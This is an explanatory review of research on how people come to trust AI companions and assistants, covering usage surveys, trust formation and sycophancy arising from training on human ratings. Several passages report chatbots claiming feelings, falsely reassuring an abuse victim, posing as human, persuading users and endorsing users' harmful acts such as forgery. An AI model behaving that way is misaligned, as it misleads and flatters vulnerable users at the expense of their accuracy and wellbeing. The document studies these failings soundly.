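# Risks to people who trust AI characters online

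## AI characters and what it means to trust one

An AI character is a conversational AI system with a stable name, personality or role, whether or not its users know it is an AI. Companies sell some of these characters as friends or romantic partners. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that a user has gradually come to treat as a confidant. People ask AI characters for advice about rashes and redundancy letters, tell them things they have told nobody else, and in some cases grow fond of them. The advice may be wrong, the company may store what users confide, and users who no longer check what a character says are easier to mislead.

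### Four kinds of character

Companion apps let people carry on a continuing social or romantic conversation with an AI character. Replika, one of the oldest, gives each user a partner to name, dress and talk to over months or years. These apps hold users' attention unusually well. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which companion apps average more than ten times as many monthly sessions as general assistant apps.

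Role-play personas are based on fictional characters, historical figures or celebrities. On the platform Character.AI, users write the characters themselves, so the choice might range from an anime villain to a dead philosopher. The user begins by pretending, much as a reader or a player does.

People mostly come to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for use as tools, and any friendship grows out of that use. Most confiding in AI probably happens with these assistants. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, while only 3% use Character.AI at all. Most of that 10% must be using other chatbots, and 44% of adults use ChatGPT.

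Some bots pose as humans, for example through a dating profile or as a friendly stranger on social media. The user then trusts a person who does not exist. Knowing about the failings of chatbots does not help them, because they have no reason to suspect they are talking to one.

The usefulness of these categories is open to dispute. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, rejects basing policy on a distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. It argues that the risks come from the underlying model and from design features that both share. That seems right about how the systems work, but the label still gives some indication of what the user wanted, and bots that hide that they are AI raise a separate problem.

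All four work in similar ways because one language model can play every part. A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. It is trained on an enormous amount of writing, including a great deal of dialogue and fiction, so it can continue the lines of almost any speaker. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, which gives it a default manner, usually that of a polite helper. Some developers train for warmth in particular. The system prompt narrows the role further. It is a block of instructions that the company or the character's writer places before the conversation, and the user normally never sees it. It can set a name, a life story, a way of talking and topics to avoid. The model does not remember past conversations by itself, so the app saves old messages or notes about them and adds the relevant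 ones to the new conversation. This is how a character can ask how a job interview went. Training, instructions and saved notes influence the replies but do not fully determine them, and as JCOTS points out, even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a 1995 paper on organisations by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They distinguish this willingness from the beliefs that contribute to it, which concern the other party's ability, goodwill and adherence to acceptable principles. Trust in this sense is needed only when something is at stake, and someone who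 checks every answer is showing little of it.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a system says or turning to it for support, and it can happen with or without trust. Someone who gets a frightening letter in a foreign language at midnight may rely on a chatbot's translation because nobody else is awake to ask, even though she doubts it. If she could easily have asked a bilingual neighbour but saw no need to, she also trusted the chatbot.

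Trust in an AI character takes two forms. Competence trust is the belief that the system knows what it is talking about, as when a parent asks an assistant how long to wait between doses of a painkiller and doesn't check the leaflet. Emotional trust is feeling safe with the system and cared for by it, as when the same parent tells it about a quarrel with a sister that no friend has heard about. Either can exist without the other, but users tend to mix them when describing their own experience. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University, wrote, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." Although being known by someone is a good reason to feel safe with them, it is a poor reason to believe what they say about medicine.

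Trust in a system is good when it matches what the system can do, which John Lee and Katrina See called calibrated trust in a 2004 review of research on trust in automation. Too much trust leads people to use a system where it fails, and too little leads them to ignore it where it works. Lee and See added that trust should be specific, varying between a system's functions and adjusting as the system changes. This is the hard part with language models, because a model may be excellent at explaining a tenancy agreement and poor at judging whether a marriage is worth saving, yet give equally fluent answers to both questions. Developers also replace models every few months, so an impression that was accurate in spring can be out of date by autumn.

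Some philosophers object that people can rely on an AI character but cannot trust it. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. Her example was Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Mark Ryan applied this distinction to AI in 2020. He argued that an AI system can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no feelings towards anyone and is not responsible for its actions.

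The objection may well be right that "trust" is the wrong word, but the danger remains. The harm comes from what the user does, such as taking tablets, sending money or cutting off a sister, and a mistaken attitude can lead to those acts as easily as a fitting one. If anything, the objection makes the user's position look worse, because a person who feels cared for by a character expects goodwill from something that, on this view, has none. The company that runs the character can still betray them, and they may not be thinking about the company at all.

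### Parasocial interaction, ELIZA and polite computer users

People formed attachments through media long before software could hold a conversation. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the relationship between broadcast performers and their audiences. A host talks to the camera as if to a friend, and viewers come to feel they know him, although he doesn't know they exist. Horton and Wohl thought that this supplemented ordinary social life for most people and replaced it for a small number. AI characters raise the same question of whether they supplement or replace social life, but they differ greatly from a television host because they reply to each person by name and about that person's own day.

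The first program to do something like that was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects a patient's words back. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here," it replied "your boyfriend made you come here." The program matched patterns and swapped pronouns without understanding anything, but users believed it understood them. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people, and he spent much of his later career warning about it.

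Others read the same behaviour more kindly. His daughter Miriam has said that he saw only foolishness in the story and missed the human need. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would make the program talk nonsense, because they wanted to keep up the illusion. If Turkle is right, telling people they are talking to a machine will achieve less than one might hope, since many already know and are helping to maintain the illusion.

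In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested this kind of observation in experiments, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one, participants were tutored by a computer and then rated its teaching. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one, just as people are more polite to someone who asks about his own performance. The participants were experienced computer users and denied that they would behave this way. Nass argued that a few social cues, such as words and turn-taking, trigger social habits even in people who don't believe the machine is a person.

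The effect may not be permanent. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023, again with desktop computers, and did not find the effect. She suggested that it occurs with technology that is still new to people. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers, and they give far richer cues than a 1990s tutoring program did. Newsday quoted the human-machine researcher Jaime Banks as telling an interviewer, "These are social things." In Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 56% of teenagers aged 13 to 18 thought that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% rejected the idea that they can feel.

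### How many people use AI characters

Estimates run from 4% to 72%. Age accounts for part of that spread, and the wording of the question for much of the rest.

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and let them interpret the word "companionship" for themselves. The Elon survey, in May, counted a list of social and emotional uses. Gallup ran the widest survey of young people, covering more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported it in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, after showing them a definition of "AI companions". McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 teenagers for Pew about particular uses of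 chatbots. Common Sense Media also asked about particular uses in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), its March 2026 survey of 1,204 children.

| Survey | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Using chatbots "for companionship", undefined | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | Social and emotional uses, from amusement to romantic chat | 27% |
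| Gault, on Gallup | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever using "digital friends or characters", including ChatGPT or Claude in that role | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US children, 9–17, who use AI | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |

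The press has reported the 72% figure most widely, and it is the easiest to misread. It includes anyone who had tried an AI companion even once, and 46% of the teenagers in that survey said they saw AI companions as tools or programs. When Robb and Mann asked about specific uses, 12% of all teenagers named emotional or mental health support and 18% named practice at conversation. McClain and colleagues, who asked about activities from the start, found 12% for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. The two surveys' headline numbers differ by a factor of six, but their results for similar uses roughly agree. About one in eight American teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support by 2025.

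Among adults the comparable figure is one in ten, rising to one in five of those under 30. JCOTS gives 14% for companionship or emotional support, which matches the sum of Pew's 10% and 4% and would double-count anyone who does both. Elon's 27% seems to be higher mainly because it includes people who use AI to amuse themselves. A third of that 27%, or about 9% of adults online, consider the AI a friend, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Another 59% figure, from the same survey, is the share who agree that AI gives them the support they need. It describes these users and not the public, because Rainie and Husser (2026) recruited 1,000 people from online panels who already used AI socially or emotionally.

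Even the number of ordinary users is uncertain. Pew found that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot, whereas *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), another Elon poll, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week alone. The surveys were three months apart, which is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Most young people who have an AI companion also have friends. About 93% of Gallup's respondents reported at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, those with AI companions most often rated their relationship with the companion as middling. Almost half of companion users in Australia called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Gault reports that users of AI companions were lonelier on average, but a single survey cannot show whether loneliness leads people to use AI companions or results from using them.

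### How far people trust them

Fewer teenagers say they trust AI companions than use them. When Robb and Mann asked teenagers how far they trusted information or advice from AI companions, 23% answered "quite a bit" or "completely", 27% "somewhat", and 50% a little or not at all. Younger teenagers were more trusting, with 27% of those aged 13 and 14 giving one of the top two answers, against 20% of those aged 15 to 17. The survey put this question to every teenager in the sample, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so trust among users may be higher. The question also measured only competence trust, because it was about information and advice. A teenager who thinks a character is often wrong could still feel safer with it than with anyone at school.

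The 2026 Common Sense survey comes closer to measuring emotional trust. Among children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, a quarter (about 8% of all children aged 9 to 17) said they sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do. Only 5% of all children would take such problems to a chatbot before any person, but the figure is higher among lonely or unhappy children, at 14% of those who often feel lonely and 16% of those who rate their happiness at six or lower out of ten. For questions about health or their bodies, 12% of all children and 27% of daily AI users would ask a chatbot first.

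People can also use chatbots while being quite suspicious of them. Adults under 30 are the most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots, yet 49% of them said in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that chatbots hurt people who turn to them because of loneliness. In the Elon poll by Rainie and Anderson, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated. Some of these people presumably rely on something they do not trust, and others may think the danger applies to somebody else, but the surveys cannot distinguish between the two groups.

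The surveys also do not measure calibration, which would require comparing each person's trust with the accuracy of the answers that person receives. The closest item is a true-or-false question in the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, where only 35% of children rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. The question is a crude test, since current models do get many such judgements right. But a child who believes the statement without qualification has little reason to check anything a character says.

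## How people come to trust an AI character

Few people set out to trust a chatbot. They ask it something practical, find the answer helpful, and some weeks later write to it about a quarrel or a bad night. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this change. The University of Glasgow study followed 24 adults who already used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a diary form after each such conversation, producing 92 entries. Most also shared transcripts, 75 in total, and all gave an interview.

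The researchers pieced together a sequence from the interviews, beginning with doubt or a feeling that AI is coming anyway. People then check some answers, learn to steer the replies and form an idea of what they are talking to. Some end up using the AI habitually and feeling close to it. The sequence is plausible, but it is based on what people remembered. The researchers also excluded anyone taking mental health medication, and because they recruited only regular users, they missed people who tried confiding in a chatbot and gave up. Experiments have since tested several of the steps, with mixed results.

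### Human-like cues

People quickly anthropomorphise chatbots, meaning that they attribute human characteristics to them. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes after being told that it was a chatbot. About 68% rated it as human-like. When asked what had made it feel human or otherwise, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's grasp of their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or warmth. But 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious on a questionnaire that used the word, so the questionnaire may have produced some of the apparent belief that it was conscious.

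The same team then built more and less human-like versions and tested them with 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a first name, a human emoji, an informal tone, uneven timing, and instructions to show empathy and ask follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version on a five-point scale, but they did not rate it as more competent. They also did not trust it more overall, whether the researchers asked them directly or had them play an economic game for real stakes. The same design could raise trust in one country and lower it in another. Human-like cues seem to get people to treat the chatbot as a person, but not necessarily to trust it.

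The cues can also backfire. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for about a month to "Day", a companion the researchers had built and instructed to present itself as human. The participants knew from the consent form that it was an AI. Five of them objected when Day described doing physical things, such as making coffee. One said she would have felt more immersed if it had admitted it could not eat lunch.

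### Availability and the absence of judgment

All 24 of the Glasgow participants said they confided in a chatbot partly because it was convenient. A chatbot answers immediately at any hour, and users don't have to worry about boring it. Seventeen also said they felt safer than with people, because a chatbot would not think less of them or pass on what they said. A participant in the Day study said some things are easier to tell an AI than a person who might be in your class next week.

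People warm to the character because it talks like a person, yet they open up to it because they believe no person is there. This combination is probably much of the appeal, since it offers conversation without the social consequences of being overheard by someone who matters. It also means that people who call the character "safe" tend to mean safe from friends and family. Only six of the Glasgow participants worried about what companies might do with their data. Eight of Day's 22 users held things back for privacy, but Yun and colleagues had told them to talk as if in a coffee shop where anyone might be listening.

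### The first disclosures

Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, is the standard account of how people grow close. In this theory, a relationship develops as two people tell each other about more areas of their lives (breadth) and more intimate things (depth). Reciprocity drives this process, as people tend to answer a disclosure with one of about the same intimacy. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known 1997 experiment by Arthur Aron and colleagues, in which answering a series of increasingly personal questions made people feel close in a way that small talk does not.

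People can reciprocate a machine's disclosures too. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises experiments going back to 2000 in which users revealed more about themselves after a computer or chatbot had "revealed" something first. The effect depended on whether the disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate, and it may not extend beyond disclosure. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, participants disclosed more when the robot prompted them directly, but they did not become more engaged otherwise. One participant said that the robot seemed to deflect questions about itself and to run out of details.

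Most chatbots rely more on questions than on confessions. In 42 of the 75 Glasgow transcripts, the chatbot asked something personal within its first three messages. Three participants had looked for a chatbot that would respond like a psychotherapist, or a prompt that would make one do so, and 82 of the 95 replies they received contained personal questions. People also disclose more to an empathetic chatbot than to a factual one, according to research reviewed in *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025). The user shares real facts, but the character has none to share in return, so it offers attention or an invented feeling.

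### Being heard and being remembered

Feeling understood is the step the Glasgow participants talked about most warmly. Psychologists who study intimacy call it perceived responsiveness, the sense that someone has understood what you said and cares about it. The transcripts show how chatbots produce it. For 14 participants, the chatbot began by restating the emotion they had described. It told 15 that their feeling was normal or understandable, and complimented or encouraged 16. Its messages were also long, averaging 266 words to the users' 38.

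Twenty-two of the 24 people described starting conversations anxious, stuck or upset and ending them calmer, lighter or more motivated, at least in the moment. That is a real benefit and a good reason to come back, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot understood them, because a phrase like "that must be very hard" fits nearly any trouble.

What a user has already confided also affects a chatbot's later answers. Kwok and colleagues scripted conversations between four language models and simulated users whose disclosures ranged from public facts to emotional vulnerability, then compared how the models replied to equally deep disclosures after different histories. The replies differed most in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The difference grew with the total amount of deep disclosure, regardless of order, and lasted for several turns after the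 conversation became light again. Because the simulated users were also language models, the experiment shows how chatbots behave but not how people would react. Still, someone who has confided in a chatbot for an hour may, without being able to tell, get a different answer to an ordinary question than a new user would.

Memory then makes the effect last from one day to the next. When Day brought up something from an earlier conversation, 13 of its 22 users became more confident and more forthcoming. One said this made Day feel like a person, but also like a robot, because people do not always remember. Another found it unsettling how much Day remembered. Before each session, one model read the user's entire history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories and a set of goals for the conversation. A second, faster model used those notes to write replies that made users feel Day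 knew them.

### Familiarity, control and habit

Seventeen of the Glasgow participants had learned to adjust how their chatbot answered. They corrected its tone, rewrote their prompts and told it what to remember, and some chatbots picked up pet names such as "mate" or "brother". Several said they trusted their chatbot because of these adjustments. One trusted the AI more because she had told it how to respond to her. Twenty-one said they remained in control and judged the answers for themselves.

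Users may well have control over how a chatbot talks, but that doesn't let them control whether it is right. A character tuned until it feels agreeable will naturally feel trustworthy. Volpato and colleagues make a related point using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between familiarity and trust. Familiarity can grow without anyone asking whether the benefits of depending on something outweigh its risks, and it can feel just like trust.

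Eleven participants had better grounds for trust because they had tested what the chatbot told them, for example by asking for references or comparing an answer with what a doctor had said. People ought to calibrate their trust this way. But they can check a chatbot's account of a medical condition far more easily than its interpretation of a partner's silence, and accurate answers about the first may lead them to trust it on the second. The study did not test whether this happens, but nine participants described drifting into emotional support after using the chatbot for other things, in one case "accidentally".

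By the late stage, which 11 of the 24 described, asking the chatbot had become a habit. One participant said that after six months it "kind of happens automatically". Another still thought of the chatbot as perhaps a best friend, while acknowledging that it had no face, body or real emotions. The chatbots' language encouraged this. In half of the participants' transcripts, the chatbot repeatedly told them that it would always be there, and in eight participants' transcripts it claimed to be present with them or to have feelings. One chatbot wrote, "I feel this in my bones." Another user had cut off an abusive relative and feared that the relative would turn up. That user's chatbot claimed to have seen many people in the same situation and said that their abusers had never found them.

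Volpato and colleagues conclude that this personal, positive and persuasive style seems to discourage users from remembering that they are talking to a machine. They inferred this from the transcripts and did not measure it. Of the 24 people interviewed, 22 described the chatbot as a mixture of human-like and machine-like qualities, and several talked about role play or suspended disbelief. So users probably forget only for a time during the conversation and don't come to believe that the chatbot is human, but they may still act on its advice before the conversation ends.

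### Does warmth buy trust?

Designers and critics of AI characters tend to agree that warmth earns trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this on 407 people in the United Kingdom. The participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting aside money to cover the project's risks. They decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After questioning an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated, they decided again.

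All participants received the same counterarguments, in one of four styles. The warm assistant began by praising the question and used emojis throughout its answers. The contextualized one explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants rated the warm versions as warmer and the contextualized ones as more personal.

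Neither warmth nor contextualization changed trust significantly. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Each cue alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about seven points, but the assistant with both cues was about as persuasive as the plain one. The single-cue results are fragile because both effects were smaller than a sample of this size can reliably detect. They also lost significance once the analysis accounted for the length and readability of the answers, which the cues had changed.

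Across the groups, between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an AI, so some of the switching may come from being asked twice, but the imbalance between the two directions suggests that the assistant caused most of it.

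Trust still mattered, but its two forms had opposite effects. With the other kind of trust held equal, participants with more competence trust lost more confidence in the experts, and those with more emotional trust lost less. The two effects were almost the same size, so a participant who scored high on both was hardly easier to persuade than one who scored low on both. Participants were easier to persuade the more their competence trust exceeded their emotional trust. Only competence trust had a detectable effect on the decision itself. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the second decision, so people may have rated the assistant as competent because it had just convinced them.

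Several things could explain why this clashes with the common view. Much of the evidence for that view is correlational. People who find an AI warm also say they trust it, but trusting an AI could make it seem warmer, or a good experience could lead to both. Chatbots are also friendly by default now. Participants rated even the neutral versions 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the emojis may have added little, and they may have looked unserious in a discussion of flood risk. The Glasgow participants valued feeling understood, and praise and emojis offer only a weak form of that. The assistant also never agreed with its users, and agreement does raise trust.

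The study's main limitation is its setting. Participants typically finished in 12 minutes, and their decisions concerned a fictional city and could not hurt them. The scenario did not involve loneliness or confiding in the AI. I don't expect the finding to apply to a companion that someone has talked to every night for months, and even a four-week trial of relationship-seeking behaviour covers only the start of such a bond. For brief advice on an impersonal question, though, the study is good evidence that making an AI character seem friendly does not make people trust it more.

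In a second experiment, an AI's influence on users increased without any change in their trust. For *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. Matching the AI's manner to the user's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. When the AI framed its arguments around the user's circumstances and values, 59% of users changed their ranking, compared with 35% otherwise, and rankings moved towards the AI's choice. Users said this AI had influenced them more, but did not rate it as more trustworthy, likeable or intelligent.

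The two experiments had different results on whether tailoring a message to someone makes it more persuasive, perhaps because an appeal to their values gives them a reason to agree, while an analogy from their hobby does not. In both experiments, ratings of trust barely changed. A company could therefore test a persuasive new feature, find little change in trust, and wrongly conclude that the feature was harmless.

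### Why knowing that it is software changes so little

Most users' trust in an AI character survives being told that there is no person behind the words, so it does not depend entirely on believing that there is one. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to artificial agents and to humans who performed equally well. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

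| Response | Artificial agent compared with human |
|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 (no significant difference) |
| Trust reported by participants | −0.11 (no significant difference) |
| Self-disclosure | +0.03 (no significant difference) |
| Likeability | −0.35 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 |
| Helpful or generous behaviour | −0.65 |
| Perceived capacity to act intentionally | −0.71 |

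People liked the agents less than they liked humans, thought them less capable and treated them less generously, but relied on them and confided in them about as much. The result for reported trust is the least certain, and people may report slightly less trust in agents than in humans. The studies date from 2003 to 2024 and include robots, games and service counters, so few resemble a long friendship with a chatbot. Still, they weaken the idea that people must like an agent, or believe it has a mind, before they will trust it.

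The social habits that Nass described are one explanation. Zhou and colleagues also describe a rival one, the threshold model of social influence, in which automatic reactions depend on how realistic the behaviour is, while deliberate reactions are stronger when people believe they are dealing with a human. This model fits the table fairly well, since generosity involves deciding what one owes the other party, and chatting openly may not.

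The Day study shows the split within individual users. At the end of the month, the researchers showed users the profiles, the stored memories and the instructions that had made Day either stay on a subject or switch between subjects. One user decided that Day had been "the mastermind" of their conversations. Another was unconcerned and said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. Many realized that Day had been following a fixed pattern when it seemed to take a hint, but they kept saying that it "wanted depth", and 16 of the 22 still credited it with adapting to them.

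Some of that is only a manner of speaking, as when a driver says the car does not want to start, but the guilt is harder to explain away. One man had been telling Day that he ate pencils, to see how it would respond, and stopped because he felt he was being mean to someone. Thirteen of the 22 only ever called Day "it", but a person can do that and still feel bad about teasing a machine.

### When the character admits a mistake

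Chatbots eventually get something wrong, and what happens next affects whether people still trust them. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a sociable chatbot called Drew. Drew swapped favourite foods with them and then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third read a correction on a web page, a third received it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third received it from Drew.

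All three corrections reduced the false belief by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3 points on a seven-point scale. But people who heard Drew make the correction rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. The gap in ratings of Drew's expertise was nearly the same. Sen and Lee did not measure trust before the error, so they cannot say whether admitting it prevented a loss of trust or produced a gain. Users who had disclosed more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when the correction came from Drew.

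The comments show that people reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness. In the web-page group, one person thought that Drew had seemed credible "because he was so pleasant". Someone in the Dr. Kerry group decided that the friendliness had been a cover for lying. Those whom Drew had corrected tended to see honesty, and one concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources". Drew had done neither, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. A character that admits a mistake behaves well and spares its users a false belief, but one admission is weak evidence of how many other errors it left unmentioned. Users who respond by trusting the character more in general become less well calibrated.

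### Who trusts most

In the Harborview experiment, people who used chatbots more often trusted them more, and frequency of use was the strongest measured predictor of both competence trust and emotional trust. That fits the Glasgow account of habit, although people who trust chatbots will also use them more. Agreeable and conscientious people reported more trust of both kinds. In the Common Sense Media survey, younger teenagers were more trusting than older ones.

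Need may affect trust more than personality does. Volpato and colleagues cite research on social anxiety in which people with more severe problems came to trust AI because it seemed empathetic and did not judge them, while people with milder problems were reluctant to trust it because of its inaccuracy and poor memory. They also cite work linking loneliness to emotional trust and attachment. If these findings hold, the people a bad answer could harm most may be judging the chatbot more by its manner than by its accuracy.

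How human a chatbot seems varies by country. In a study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave an average human-likeness rating of 3.98 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age and then fell, and did not differ between men and women. These figures are a poor guide to who trusts chatbots most, because human-likeness and trust diverged in the same team's second experiment.

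Knowing about AI offers limited protection. In the Harborview experiment, participants who described themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice over the experts' advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these users may have overrated their own ability to judge what the assistant told them.

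## Why characters built to be liked can be less reliable

Some ways of making a chatbot more likeable also make it more likely to agree with false claims, so judging a chatbot by its manner can mislead people. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so measuring it requires knowing whether the user was right.

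### How ratings teach a model to agree

Most chatbots are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. If the raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model scores agreement higher and the chatbot learns to agree.

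*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. Replies are usually scored so that the gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one reply to the other. A one-point gap means that raters choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. An idealised version of the training multiplies the chance of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores, then rescales the chances so that they add up to one.

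Suppose that before training on ratings, a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections. If β, which sets how strongly training favors high-scoring replies, is 1, the model ends up agreeing 40% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. A model that started at 1% would still be below 3% with β at 1. Training on ratings therefore does the most damage where the model was unsure to begin with. When β is very high, a few agreeing replies with unusually high scores can be enough to make the model agree, even if corrections score better on average.

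Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful where it favoured correction.

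In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak preference for flattery, so a liking for flattery may not fully explain why these characters can be less reliable. The Meta team graded replies in three public collections of human ratings. When one reply in a pair was more agreeable, raters picked it about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

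The two collections gave different results for users who were wrong on a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, the winning reply was clearly more likely to be the more agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values, the winning reply was slightly less likely to be the more agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because they share the mistake in it. These results fit that conjecture, but the collections also differ in other ways.

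Developers also use AI models as raters, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model on the criteria for 20 such values, and other copies on criteria for their opposites.

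All 20 values produced more wrongful agreement than their opposites, with an average of 39.9% against 36.9%. The gap for supportiveness was six percentage points. The researchers picked these values because they expected them to cause problems, and values picked at random increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The average gap of three points is also small, though it grew at every check up to the end of training.

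### Why users reward it

Sycophancy would be easier to get rid of if users disliked it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models side with their users and how that affects people. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several companies whose models anyone can download.

In response to general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the author to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the author in 51% of them. When statements described harmful acts, such as lying about a document or forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the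 act 47% of the time.

The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That number seems to be the average of the three figures, so it is best read as percentage points. The rates also leave out replies that did not clearly take a side. A typical model took a side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements and endorsed 47% of those, or roughly one in ten of the total, which is still a lot of approval for forgery and deceit.

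Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to take their side or to disapprove. Everyone then rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

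| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

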